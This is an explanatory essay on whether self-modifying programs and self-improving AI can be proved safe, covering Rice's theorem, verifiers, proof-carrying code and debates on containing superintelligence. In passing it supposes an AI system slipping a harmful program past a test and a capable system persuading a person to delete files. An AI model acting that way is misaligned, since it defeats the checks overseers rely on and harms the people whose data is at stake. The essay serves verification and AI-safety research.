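# Proving Self-Modifying Programs Safe: Limits, the Do-Nothing Baseline and Modular Verification

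## Programs, specifications and what a safety proof says

A self-modifying program changes its own instructions while it runs. For example, a just-in-time compiler writes machine code during a run and then executes it, and malware often arrives scrambled and unpacks itself on the victim's machine. An artificial intelligence system that improves its own code might pass through many versions that no person wrote or read, so its designers would like some assurance, before they start it, that no later version will do harm. Proof is the strongest assurance mathematics can offer about software, and since the early 2000s researchers have asked how much they can prove about programs of this kind.

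Rice's theorem, a classical result in the theory of computation, rules out any procedure that correctly sorts all programs by what they do, but it leaves open the possibility of proving particular programs safe. Explaining why requires some definitions.

### Programs, behaviour and verifiers

A program is a finite text in a language that some machine can run. Its behaviour on a given input is the sequence of visible actions it takes. For a backup program, these are the copies it makes, the files it deletes and the messages it shows, but not its internal bookkeeping. Two programs with different texts can behave identically, and changing one character can alter a program's behaviour completely. This causes much of the difficulty in this subject, because a verifier has to determine something about the behaviour from the text.

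A program's visible behaviour can be defined narrowly or widely. In computability theory, it is traditionally just the output the program returns for each input. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on gatekeeping AI agents, uses a wider definition that also includes the operations a program performs and what it publishes while it runs. The wider definition is better for safety, because under the narrow one a program that wipes somebody's disk and then returns the right total counts as correct.

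A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. Two examples are "never delete a file unless a second copy exists", which is a safety property, and "eventually copy every new file", which is a liveness property. A program meets a specification if it behaves as the statement requires on every input, including inputs that no tester thought of.

A verifier is a procedure that examines a program, or a proof about it, and reports whether the program meets a specification. The verifier is sound if it never approves a program that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every program that meets it. Neither property is useful alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Practical tools are usually sound but incomplete, and return "unknown" for programs they cannot settle. A backup program that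 gets an "unknown" may still be safe, and its author can restructure the code and try again.

Often the verifier only checks a certificate, which is finite evidence such as a formal proof. Finding a proof can take years or never succeed, while checking one only requires going through it line by line. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) points out that a sound checker accepts only correct answers, but there is no guarantee that it will ever be given one.

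A set of programs is decidable if some procedure always stops and correctly answers whether a given program is a member. It is confirmable if some procedure eventually answers "yes" for every member and never for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. The standard example of a set that is confirmable but not decidable is the set of programs that halt. Running a program will eventually confirm that it halts, if it does, but a program that hasn't stopped yet might still stop later.

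Lu illustrates the asymmetry with a variant that first guesses "does not halt" and switches to "halts" if the program ever stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but it certifies nothing while it remains "does not halt". If both a set and its complement are confirmable, the set is decidable, since one can alternate between the two confirming procedures until one of them answers. Undecidability alone does not determine which side, if either, is confirmable, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* goes beyond Rice's theorem on this point.

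### What a proof leaves open

A proof that a program meets its specification depends on the formal model of the machine being right and the axioms being true. It applies to the specification as written, even if the author intended something else.

Cryptographers learned this early, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, drew on their experience. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) begins with Michael Rabin, who proved in 1979 that an attacker could invert his encryption system only by factoring a large number. Nobody had proved that factoring is hard, so the proof established security only on the assumption that it is. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. The formal requirements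 had left out this possibility. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof in 2007, and Hwang and colleagues broke the scheme two years later.

Machine-checked proofs help a good deal with errors of the last kind, but they don't help with a requirement that somebody forgot to write down. MIRI concluded only that proof gives more confidence than one would otherwise have and that it complements testing.

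### Two views of self-modification

One way to describe a self-modifying program is as a series of programs, each of which runs for a while, builds a successor and switches to it. This successor view fits the way people talk about AI systems that design their own replacements.

Less obviously, it also fits low-level code that overwrites itself one instruction at a time. In *On the Semantics of Self-Unpacking Malware Code*, Debray, Coogan and Townsend count a run as code-modifying only if it writes to a memory location and later executes what that location holds. They divide the run into phases, each the longest possible stretch that executes nothing modified during that stretch. Every instruction executed in a phase is therefore the same as it was when the phase began, so each phase runs one fixed program. The Rustock malware, for instance, has three snapshots, each a different program: a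 small unpacking routine, the loader it produces, and the final code that the loader unpacks.

The interpreter view treats the same run as the work of a single program that never changes. An interpreter is a program that reads another program as data and carries out its instructions. A processor does the same job in hardware. Here is the whole of it, in a simplified form of the language that Debray and colleagues define:

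```
memory   = initial program and its data
position = address of the first instruction
repeat:
    instruction = decode(memory[position])
    if instruction is HALT: stop
    (memory, position) = execute(instruction, memory, position)
```

These lines stay the same throughout. The `execute` step may write a number into any memory cell, including one that holds an instruction the loop has not reached yet. When the loop reaches that cell, it decodes the number stored there. Self-modification is therefore an ordinary memory write followed later by an ordinary read.

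*Modelling Metamorphism by Abstract Interpretation*, by Dalla Preda, Giacobazzi and colleagues, illustrates the loop with a fourteen-instruction program that reads numbers and halves them, rounding up. Between inputs, the program copies two of its own instructions to a free area of memory and replaces the originals with a jump to the copies. Given 7 and then 6, it computes 4 with its original code and 3 through the relocated code. Dalla Preda and colleagues also prove that, over complete runs, following the machine instruction by instruction and noting each new version of the code yields the same sequences of versions as stepping directly from one version to the next.

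The translation also works in smaller settings. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) deals with simple machines that can replace their own transition rules. A machine's state p and its current rule set θ can be treated as a single state (p, θ) of a larger machine whose rules are fixed. *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* gives a constructive method for rewriting self-modifying programs as non-modifying ones.

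A program doesn't need special abilities to examine itself. By the recursion theorem, for any procedure p that takes a program text and an input, there is a program p′ that behaves on input x exactly as p does when p is given the text of p′ and x. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) summarizes this by saying that every procedure might as well use its own source code.

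### What rewriting cannot add

Lu gives the precise version for self-improving agents. Let A stand for whatever outside source of answers the agent may consult, such as a database (or nothing at all). Put everything changeable into one state s: the problem-solver, the memory, the training code, the evaluator, and the improver that writes the next version. A single transition rule T, computable with access to A, takes each state to the next:

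sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ)

If the whole process halts on every input and correctly answers some yes-or-no problem D, then an ordinary program can compute D from A. The proof is essentially the loop above, since a fixed program can simulate T one step at a time, storing each new improver as more data. This holds however many rewrites there are, and even though the improver rewrites itself. So no amount of revision can give such an agent a procedure that decides halting for all programs with access to A.

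The bound holds only while the outside resources stay fixed. If the agent gains access to another source E, the bound becomes whatever is computable from A and E together. In Lu's example, an agent only forwards questions to E. Its code never changes, but connecting it to a richer source can extend the range of questions it answers. The choice of each new version must also be computable. For any single question, some trivial program prints the right answer, but the hard part is picking that program, so a person who picks versions by hand is also an outside resource.

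None of this limits self-improvement in practice. An agent could keep adding answers it has worked out to a stored table, so the range of questions it answers quickly would grow without limit while every version stayed within reach of the same A.

The slogan that rewriting adds nothing depends on a language expressive enough to interpret itself. *On Self-Modifying Programs* (1972) studied a much weaker formalism, Ianov schemata, in which some self-modifying schemata have fixed equivalents but certain "growing" programs fall outside the class. The slogan also covers only what a program computes, not how long it takes. In *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, Morse and Kozsik (2026) measured a basic self-modifying checksum routine that took about 7.9 times as long as a non-modifying routine written to emulate it. If a specification includes deadlines, one form may therefore meet it while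 the other does not.

Self-modification does change what a proof has to cover. Most program analysis assumes that the code stays the same while the program runs. Suppose the proof for the backup program relies on line 12 checking for a second copy before line 13 deletes the first. If another line can overwrite line 12, the proof must also show that every such write either leaves the check in place or replaces it with something equally good.

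### Three questions about safety

The question of whether self-modifying programs can be "proved safe" contains at least three others.

The universal question is whether one method can decide the safety of every program. Rice's theorem implies that none can.

The existence question is whether some useful program has a safety proof. One example is enough to show that the answer is yes, without a verdict on any other program. If only one line of the backup program can delete files, and that line always checks for a second copy first, the proof takes a few sentences (assuming nothing else removes the second copy between the check and the deletion). *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) concludes that since no program can judge an arbitrary AI system, developers should build systems with guarantees from the ground up. The limit on judging arbitrary systems does not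 rule out a safety proof for a particular one.

The persistence question is whether a program that starts out with a guarantee keeps it through its own rewrites. It has a general and a particular form. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) treats the general form. Given a fixed property and rewriting procedure, the question for every program is whether it and its rewritten version either both have the property or both lack it. No procedure answers this correctly for all programs, provided the answer is yes for some and no for others. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of matching one's rewritten version in this way, so the obstacle is again that the question covers all programs. The result leaves open the particular form, which is whether one specific program, written to accept only successors that come with a proof,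 can keep its guarantee.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduced a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI, gives a reason to prove each rewrite safe even though testing takes much less work. If each rewrite carries its own independent chance of disaster, the total risk grows with every rewrite. If tests miss a failure in one rewrite per thousand on average, a system that rewrites itself a thousand times has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through unharmed. A chain of valid proofs has no such per-step risk if its axioms are true, but a false axiom or a bug in the proof checker could undermine every proof in the chain at once.

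### What "friendly" meant

All three questions take the specification as given. The early literature on AI safety used the word "friendly" for the goal. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied the word to AI systems that make real-world plans and defined it as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions", so a system that neither harms nor helps anyone meets only half of the definition.

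Friendliness also meant more than obeying a fixed rule. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side produces fewer accidents. The rule "always drive on the right" would be far easier to verify, but it might be wrong. In a passage he labels a description of perfection, not a design, he adds that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was, and would redesign itself if someone later found a better philosophy of Friendliness.

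That ideal is hard to reconcile with proof. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* deliberately holds the safety property fixed while the system changes, and it is hard to see how else one could test whether the property persists. Any system would satisfy a criterion that changed to match whatever the system did. Proving friendliness in Yudkowsky's sense would require specifying in advance which changes to the definition count as corrections, which seems at least as hard as writing the definition.

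In 2013, MIRI judged that friendliness was much harder to specify than security or safety, because it involves so much philosophy. Its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly". MIRI thought Yudkowsky, who had used similar words, probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure. Such proofs would raise confidence in the AI's friendliness but would not prove how it would behave in the physical world.

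## Why no procedure can judge every program

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly sort all programs by a property of their behaviour, unless every program has the property or none does. The theorem concerns what programs do, not what their texts look like. A procedure can check whether a program's text contains a delete instruction. It can also check whether a program stops within five steps, by running it for five steps. But no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever delete the last copy of a file. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

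### From halting to safety

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. If some procedure D were always correct, one could write a program G that takes a program's text and uses D to determine whether that program halts when given its own text. G then runs forever if D outputs "halts" and stops if D outputs "runs forever". D is therefore wrong about what G does when given its own text, so no procedure can solve the halting problem for every program and input.

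The safety case builds on this one. Take any machine M and any input w, and let the forbidden act be deleting the last copy of a file. Then write the following program, P:

```
simulate M on input w, showing nothing
delete the last copy of the file
```

The second line runs only if the first one finishes, so P is unsafe exactly when M halts on w. Building P is mechanical, because it only requires pasting M and w into a template. A procedure that could decide the safety of every program could therefore be used to settle any halting question, by building P and checking whether it is safe. No procedure can settle every halting question, so no procedure can decide the safety of every program.

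The simulation has to be isolated so that nothing M does affects the real files. If P called M directly, M might delete the file itself and then run forever, and P would be unsafe even though M never halts.

The same argument works for other properties of behaviour with a small change. The do-nothing program either has the property or lacks it. We pick a program q for which the opposite is true, and write a program that silently simulates M on w and then runs q. This program behaves like q if M halts on w, and like the do-nothing program if M never halts. A procedure that decided the property would again decide halting, so no such procedure exists. This result is Rice's theorem.

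### A program that depends on Goldbach's conjecture

P can look like a logician's trick, since M might be anything. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Tomás Pérez-Acle gives a more concrete case. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. For instance, 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. Mathematicians have been trying to prove or refute it since the eighteenth century. With file deletion as the forbidden act, the program is:

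```
for n = 4, 6, 8, 10, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        delete the last copy of the file
```

This program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true and unsafe if it is false. Any programmer can read it and see what it does at each step, so the difficulty doesn't come from obscure code. Testing doesn't help much. Pérez-Acle ran his version for up to a million steps, checking every even number up to 2,000,004, and it never performed the forbidden act. That was bound to happen, because nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. For comparison, he ran a program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and it performed the forbidden act at step 1,001.

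He suggests the Collatz conjecture as another example, but it fits less well. The conjecture is that repeatedly applying a certain simple rule brings every starting number down to 1. A program could recognise a counterexample whose sequence loops, but it might never be able to recognise one whose sequence keeps growing. A program that waits for a counterexample could therefore be safe even if the conjecture is false.

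The theorem rules out a single method that can judge every program. Such a method would settle Goldbach's conjecture, along with every other conjecture that a program could check case by case and a single counterexample could refute. The Goldbach program alone does not prove that anything is undecidable, because someone may still prove the conjecture, and the program would then have a safety proof.

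### Why violations can be confirmed and safety cannot

Watching a program run is enough to catch a violation. If the program deletes the file at step 4,000, the number 4,000 is a certificate of the violation, because anyone can run the program that far and see the deletion. But no number of steps without a deletion certifies that the program is safe, because the next step could always delete the file.

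Mathematical proof can do better than watching a program run, and for many programs it does, but no kind of checkable evidence can do so for all programs. Suppose a procedure eventually confirmed every safe program and never confirmed an unsafe one. Since P is safe exactly when M never halts, the procedure would eventually confirm every case in which M never halts. Running M confirms every case in which it does halt, so the two together would decide the halting problem. That problem is undecidable, so no such procedure can exist, although a procedure can still confirm that each unsafe program is unsafe.

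It follows that every sound proof system misses some safe programs. A procedure can go through all the system's possible proofs in order of length and list each program that a valid proof shows to be safe. Every program on the list is safe, because the system is sound. If the list eventually included every safe program, the procedure would confirm all safe programs and no unsafe ones, which is impossible. The system must miss infinitely many safe programs, because if it missed only finitely many, someone could complete the list by adding them by hand.

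For every safe program, some sound verifier approves it. A verifier that approves only that program is sound, though nobody might know that it is. Which safe programs are missed therefore depends on the verifier, and a better verifier can approve some that another misses while still missing infinitely many others.

Pérez-Acle proves that two other common requirements are harder to check than safety, because even their violations are not confirmable. One is confidentiality, which in his model means a program must publish the same sequence of messages whether a secret bit is 0 or 1. Suppose a program publishes "0" immediately if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, it first simulates M and publishes "0" only if M halts. When M never halts, the program leaks the secret, since one run publishes a message and the other publishes nothing. But an observer still waiting for the second run's message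 can't tell whether it is late or will never come.

The other requirement, that the program eventually answers every request, is a liveness property. Compliance with it is not confirmable. Consider a program that simulates M for n steps on request number n, then runs forever if M has halted and answers otherwise. This program answers every request if M never halts, but if M halts at step 1,000, it answers only the requests numbered below 1,000. No finite number of answers therefore proves that it will keep answering. Violations are not confirmable either, because a program that answers only after M halts might still answer, however long it has already run.

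He also proves a general rule that explains these cases. A requirement on visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when some procedure can list a collection of finite records such that a program complies if and only if it produces at least one of them. "On the first test input, write a log entry before touching any file" is confirmable, because once the program has done this, nothing it does later can undo it. He recommends phrasing requirements this way where possible. The advice is sound but limited, because most of what people want from a safe program is that it never does certain things.

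### A safe program that a given verifier misses

The argument above shows that every sound verifier misses some safe programs without pointing to one. Pérez-Acle constructs one. By the recursion theorem, a program may refer to its own text, so for any verifier V one can write this program, q:

```
for each possible certificate c:
    if V accepts c as evidence that this program is safe:
        delete the last copy of the file
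```

If V accepted some certificate for q, the search would find it and q would delete the file. V would then have approved an unsafe program. A sound V therefore accepts no certificate for q. The search goes on forever and q never deletes anything, so q is safe even though V never approves it.

The text of q is V's text plus a fixed amount of surrounding code, so if V is n bits long, q is n bits plus a constant, however sophisticated V is. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple sound verifiers whose texts ran from 64 to 409 characters, and the surrounding code added between 938 and 949 characters. None of the verifiers approved its q, and none of the q programs performed the forbidden act in 100,000 steps. These tests only illustrate the result, which V's soundness guarantees.

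The last few lines prove that q is safe, but V cannot prove it. The proof assumes that V is sound, and V has no certificate that uses that assumption. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) turn this gap into a claim about AI in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, using definitions that differ a lot from ordinary usage. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". Trust is the assumption that the system is safe. A system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to some instance of a task, the system has at least some chance of solving that instance too. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once.

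The simplest version of the argument involves a system A that judges whether programs always stop. A program P runs A on P's own text, loops forever if A answers "well-behaved", and stops otherwise. If A is safe, it can't answer "well-behaved", because P would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So A gives some other answer and P stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that P always stops, but A can never answer "well-behaved" for P.

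That version assumes that A is deterministic and always finishes. To remove both assumptions, Panigrahy and Sharan use a new program that takes another program P and a written record T of A's run on P. The new program first checks that A could have produced T. If so, and if T ends with the verdict that P is well-behaved, it runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the output with "Not" in front. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is safe, P stops whenever such a record approves it, so the new program always stops. But if A could produce a record approving the new program, then the new program, given its own text and that record, would have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible. No possible run of A can therefore approve the new program, so even a randomised A has no chance of giving the right answer.

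The proof is correct, but its headline result depends heavily on the definitions. By these definitions, a system that gave accurate instructions for making a poison would be "safe", and a system that outperformed every human at everything else would not be "AGI" if it failed on one program written specifically against it. Another system that assumed A is safe could easily solve that instance, although it would fail on a different program written against it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions may be good enough in practice. They also distance themselves from J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematical insight exceeds anything a machine can do. For self-modifying programs, the most useful point seems to be the difference between trusting a verifier from outside and having the verifier rely on its own soundness. This difference matters directly when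 a program must trust its successor's proofs.

### What a time limit changes

A time limit makes safety decidable. To find out whether a program deletes the last copy within T steps, one can run it in isolation for T steps. The halting problem may therefore seem to have little to do with real programs, which run under time limits on computers with finite memory.

By Pérez-Acle's time-budget theorem, a verifier that is right about every program with time limit T must take roughly T steps in the worst case, up to a constant factor on machines that simulate one another efficiently. The proof uses a program that runs the verifier on the program's own text, then deletes the file if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Any verdict that leaves the program enough time to act on it is therefore wrong, so the verifier can be right only by using up roughly the program's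 whole time limit.

The program is short even though it has to contain the number T, because a limit of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write down. The time needed to check a program can therefore grow exponentially with the written length of the program and its time limit.

If a program's memory is finite, its safety is decidable in principle, but checking it can still be infeasible. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so after 2ᵐ steps it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. If it has done nothing forbidden by then, it never will. With just 300 bits, though, 2ᵐ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and some small programs force an always-correct verifier to take on the order of that many steps.

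Pérez-Acle tested this by running eight verifiers, each on the program written to defeat it, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The verifier that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction. The theorem applies only to verifiers that must give a correct yes or no about every program. A verifier that may answer "unknown" can be much faster, and the theorem does not restrict average running time.

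### What random programs show

These constructions all use programs written to cause trouble. To see how often trouble arises by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with a few registers, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He then compared each program's true behaviour with the verdict of a test that ran it for a fixed number of steps.

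Only 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden act almost immediately. At every program length, the median first violation came between step 2 and step 6. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program of length 4, but the share it missed rose steadily with length, to 30.2 per cent at length 24. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. Across the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

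For confidentiality, by contrast, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs from 64 steps on, depending on their length, and running it for longer did not reduce the errors. Nearly all these programs were rejected because they published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so at any cut-off one run had published more than the other. At the two longest limits he examined in detail, this explained every wrong rejection.

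He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". That is fair for these randomly generated programs, but the figures are not an estimate for real software. Randomly chosen instructions rarely produce a program that waits a long time before doing something important, whereas ordinary programmers write such programs constantly. A backup program that prunes old copies once a year may run for billions of steps before it reaches the code that could delete the wrong file, so a 128-step test would not reveal whether that code is safe.

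The figures also leave out the programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not establish. He labelled a run only when he had definite grounds, such as the program halting or returning to an earlier state. This avoids false labels, but very late violations are more likely to be among the programs he set aside. A person or an AI system trying to get a harmful program past a test also doesn't choose one at random. The Goldbach program passes a million-step test, and it is easy to write a program that counts to ten million before it deletes the file.

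### From "not all" to "none"

Several authors have tried to use results of this kind to show that safe AI, or at least provably safe AI, is impossible. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made an early attempt. According to a 2016 post on the blog Nintil, he had sketched a proof ten years earlier that provably friendly AI was impossible, but the proof turned out not to be solid.

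As a commenter on the Nintil post reconstructed the argument, a proof that an AI system is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. The commenter objected that a proof of "if this system is powerful, it is safe" would be extremely valuable even if nobody could prove that the system was powerful. This objection seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it already contains the idea of proving safety separately from usefulness.

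In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) showed that very powerful programs for learning to predict sequences of data must be complex, and that beyond a moderate level of complexity, incompleteness prevents mathematicians from finding them by analysis. He took this as a limit on the mathematical study of intelligent systems in general. But the theorem is about proving that a predictor works well, and a proof that a program never performs a particular act need not establish how well it predicts.

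In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues used the construction of P to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will cause harm. They then added the premise that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would be general enough to run any program as part of its own work. Guaranteeing its safety would then mean guaranteeing the safety of arbitrary programs, which is impossible.

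In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. It points out that engineers are interested in particular programs and choose which ones to write. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The added premise need not hold either, because engineers could build a highly capable system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

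The theorem establishes that every verifier fails to judge some program correctly. The pessimistic conclusion requires a different claim, that no sound verifier can approve the AI system in question. The theorem doesn't imply this claim, which is false for any program that is in fact safe. Computability theory doesn't determine in advance whether anyone can find a convincing proof for a particular AI system.

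Assuming that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs does not repair the argument. If a system runs any program it receives with full access to the files, it is easy to judge as unsafe, because someone could give it a program that deletes them. If it instead runs every program inside a seal that cannot reach the delete operation, it never deletes anything, even though nobody can predict which programs will halt. The proof of undecidability itself depends on such a seal, since P must simulate M without letting M touch the files. Running arbitrary programs therefore makes safety hard to judge only when what those programs do can affect whether the forbidden act takes place.

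Alfonseca and colleagues could fairly answer that harm to people isn't a single operation that an engineer can block. A system with no access to files might still persuade somebody to delete them. That is a serious difficulty, but it concerns how to write the specification and model the world, and it would remain even if the halting problem were solvable. In its reply, CSER similarly concedes that complex programs can be very hard to predict in practice. It rejects only the claim that computability theory makes prediction impossible.

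The stronger reading still appears in the literature. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list the "uncontainability" of superintelligence as a proven theorem, next to Rice's theorem, and conclude that such results "deny 100%-guarantees for security". This is correct in the sense that no method can guarantee the security of every system, but some systems can still be proved to meet a stated specification, under assumptions about the hardware and the world. Haider, in a paper on AI containment, also argues from incompleteness and the halting problem, and defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. A safety proof requires far less than full predictability. For example, we can prove that a backup program never deletes the last copy of a file even if we don't know which files it will copy tomorrow.

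The limit matters to anyone who has to judge programs they didn't write. An app store, or a gatekeeper that reviews code from an untrusted AI system, can't choose which programs it receives. It has to reject or leave undecided some safe programs, and a clever author can always write more of them. Engineers who write their own program can instead discard a design they can't prove safe and write a different one. A self-modifying program can do the same with its successors, provided that its rules make it reject every candidate that lacks a safety proof.

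## Proving safety for programs written to be provable

Rice's theorem does not rule out a verifier that may answer "unknown". Such a verifier does not need to settle Goldbach's conjecture. It can look for one kind of proof and approve only the programs for which that proof works.

### Approving a program without running it

A widely used kind of proof works by over-approximation. The verifier groups the program's states, of which there may be infinitely many, into a few classes. It then follows every move between classes that might occur, including some the real program never makes. If this larger set of possibilities contains nothing forbidden, the program is safe.

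Suppose a backup program must never delete the last copy of a file. This rule depends on the number of copies on the disk, which could be any number. We sort the numbers into three classes: "none", "one" and "many", where "many" means two or more. Copying the file leads from "one" to "many", or stays in "many". Deleting a copy leads from "one" to "none", which the rule forbids. The class "many" doesn't record whether there were two copies or ten, so the verifier has to allow for a deletion from "many" leading to either "one" or "many".

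Now consider a program that starts with one copy and repeats two lines forever:

```
repeat:
    copy the file
    delete one copy
```

The class is "one" at the start, "many" after the copying, and "one" or "many" after the deletion. The verifier then runs a second round from each of these two classes. Copying leads to "many" from either, and deleting again leads to "one" or "many". The second round produces no new classes, so no later round can, and the verifier stops. The class "none" never occurs, so the program is safe however long it runs.

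Induction shows that the list of possible classes at each line is an invariant. The list is correct at the start, and every real step stays within it because the verifier accounted for every move the step could make. The search ends because the list only grows and there are finitely many combinations of a line and a class.

The same three classes fail on another program that is just as safe:

| Line | Real number of copies | Classes the verifier allows |
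|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | one |
| copy the file | 2 | many |
| copy the file | 3 | many |
| delete one copy | 2 | one, many |
| delete one copy | 1 | none, one, many |

The class "many" includes both two copies and three, so after the first deletion the verifier must allow for a single remaining copy, which the second deletion would remove. It returns "unknown", although the real program always ends with one copy. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026), a paper on AI agents that set up verification tasks, calls such false alarms spurious violations.

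Splitting "many" into "two" and "three or more" is enough to get this program approved. But the finer classes fail for a program that makes three extra copies and then deletes three, and any finite list of classes fails for a long enough program of the same kind. The program's author can instead change each deletion line to "if there are at least two copies, delete one". The verifier then never has to consider a deletion from "one", so the original three classes suffice. The extra test takes a little running time and never changes what this program does, but it lets a very simple tool prove the program safe.

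### Sending the proof along with the program

Finding the invariant for a large program can be very hard. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, gives that job to the program's producer. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends the program with a certificate. From the program's text, the recipient's computer works out a formula which, if true, implies that the program obeys the policy. It then checks that the certificate proves this formula. If someone alters the program in transit, the computer works out the formula from the altered text, so the old proof either fails the check or still shows that the altered program is safe.

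For the copy-and-delete loop, the certificate could be two notes: at least one copy exists at the top of the loop, and at least two exist after the copying. The checker goes through the lines once and confirms that each leads from one note to the next. The checker can be small because it doesn't have to search for anything. The recipient has to trust the checker, the step that produces the formula, and the hardware, but not the producer or the tools that found the proof.

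### What an admission rule needs

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* includes a general theorem about such mechanisms. Let P be the set of all programs that comply with some requirement, and let O be the programs a gatekeeper is obliged to admit, all of which comply. The gatekeeper then needs to admit some set A that contains all of O and nothing outside P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Pérez-Acle calls such a set a separator. A gatekeeper that always accepts or rejects exists exactly when some decidable set is a separator. If the gatekeeper may never answer for some programs, the separator only needs to be confirmable. Both results hold because the programs a correct gatekeeper admits form a separator, and a procedure that recognises a separator can serve as the gatekeeper. The obstacle from the halting problem returns if O is too large, for instance if the gatekeeper must admit every safe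 program.

His simplest separator contains only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, which anyone can recognise from their text. A more useful separator contains the programs accepted by the eBPF verifier, which admits small extensions into an operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe. Proof-carrying code also fits the theorem, because the programs for which a valid proof exists form a confirmable separator, although checking any one proof always finishes.

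The theorem doesn't establish how many useful programs a separator contains. To get a rough idea of how many safe programs a rule excludes, Pérez-Acle listed every machine of a simple kind with three, four and five states, which gave 2,744 machines at three states and 5,153,632 at five. The crudest safety rule admits a machine only if the forbidden act appears nowhere in it. This rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9 per cent at three states to 47.3 per cent at five. For confidentiality, the rule "publish nothing at all" admitted a smaller share of the safe machines, which fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent.

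These machines are small enough to check exactly, so the losses come from crude rules, not from undecidability. When the first rule rejects a safe machine, the forbidden act appears only in a state that the machine's run never reaches, and a reachability check can detect this. Better methods recover much of the loss on small cases. In another of his experiments, which covered all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions, sound methods certified 98.2 per cent for safety, but for confidentiality they certified only 42.6 per cent of the programs with a known answer.

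### Operations with known properties, and machines that halt

A programmer can also restrict the parts used to build a program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start with a finite set of models that provably have a property and operations that provably preserve it. Every one of the infinitely many finite combinations then has the property too. Their example is a feed-forward neural network, which passes numbers through a fixed series of layers. Each layer takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts.

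They then assume a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. If every input is L bits long, one can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. This shows whether the network's outputs are always acceptable, but it would take far too long for inputs of realistic length. A design that needs less computation applies the judge to each output as the network produces it, and replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. The combined system always satisfies the judge without anyone having to analyse the network, but it runs more slowly than the network alone and gives some useless answers.

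Loops can break this guarantee. A developer can cut a language model off after a fixed number of steps, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may never finish, so the judge may never receive a final output. Melo and colleagues therefore require a guarantee that the system halts, such as a counter that eventually forces it into a final state it cannot leave. They acknowledge that a system that halts may still be misaligned, because halting only makes alignment decidable. They also acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

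Halting matters less to proving safety than their title suggests. Suppose a program takes an even number from 4 upwards, checks whether it is the sum of two primes, and deletes the last copy of a file if it isn't. This program halts on every input, but proving it safe on all of them would require proving Goldbach's conjecture. The network's safety was decidable because the network always halted and its inputs had a fixed length. A program also doesn't have to halt to be provably safe. The copy-and-delete loop runs forever, and the proof that it is safe is very short. An agent could also submit each action to the judge before taking it, and then each decision would have to finish but the whole run would not.

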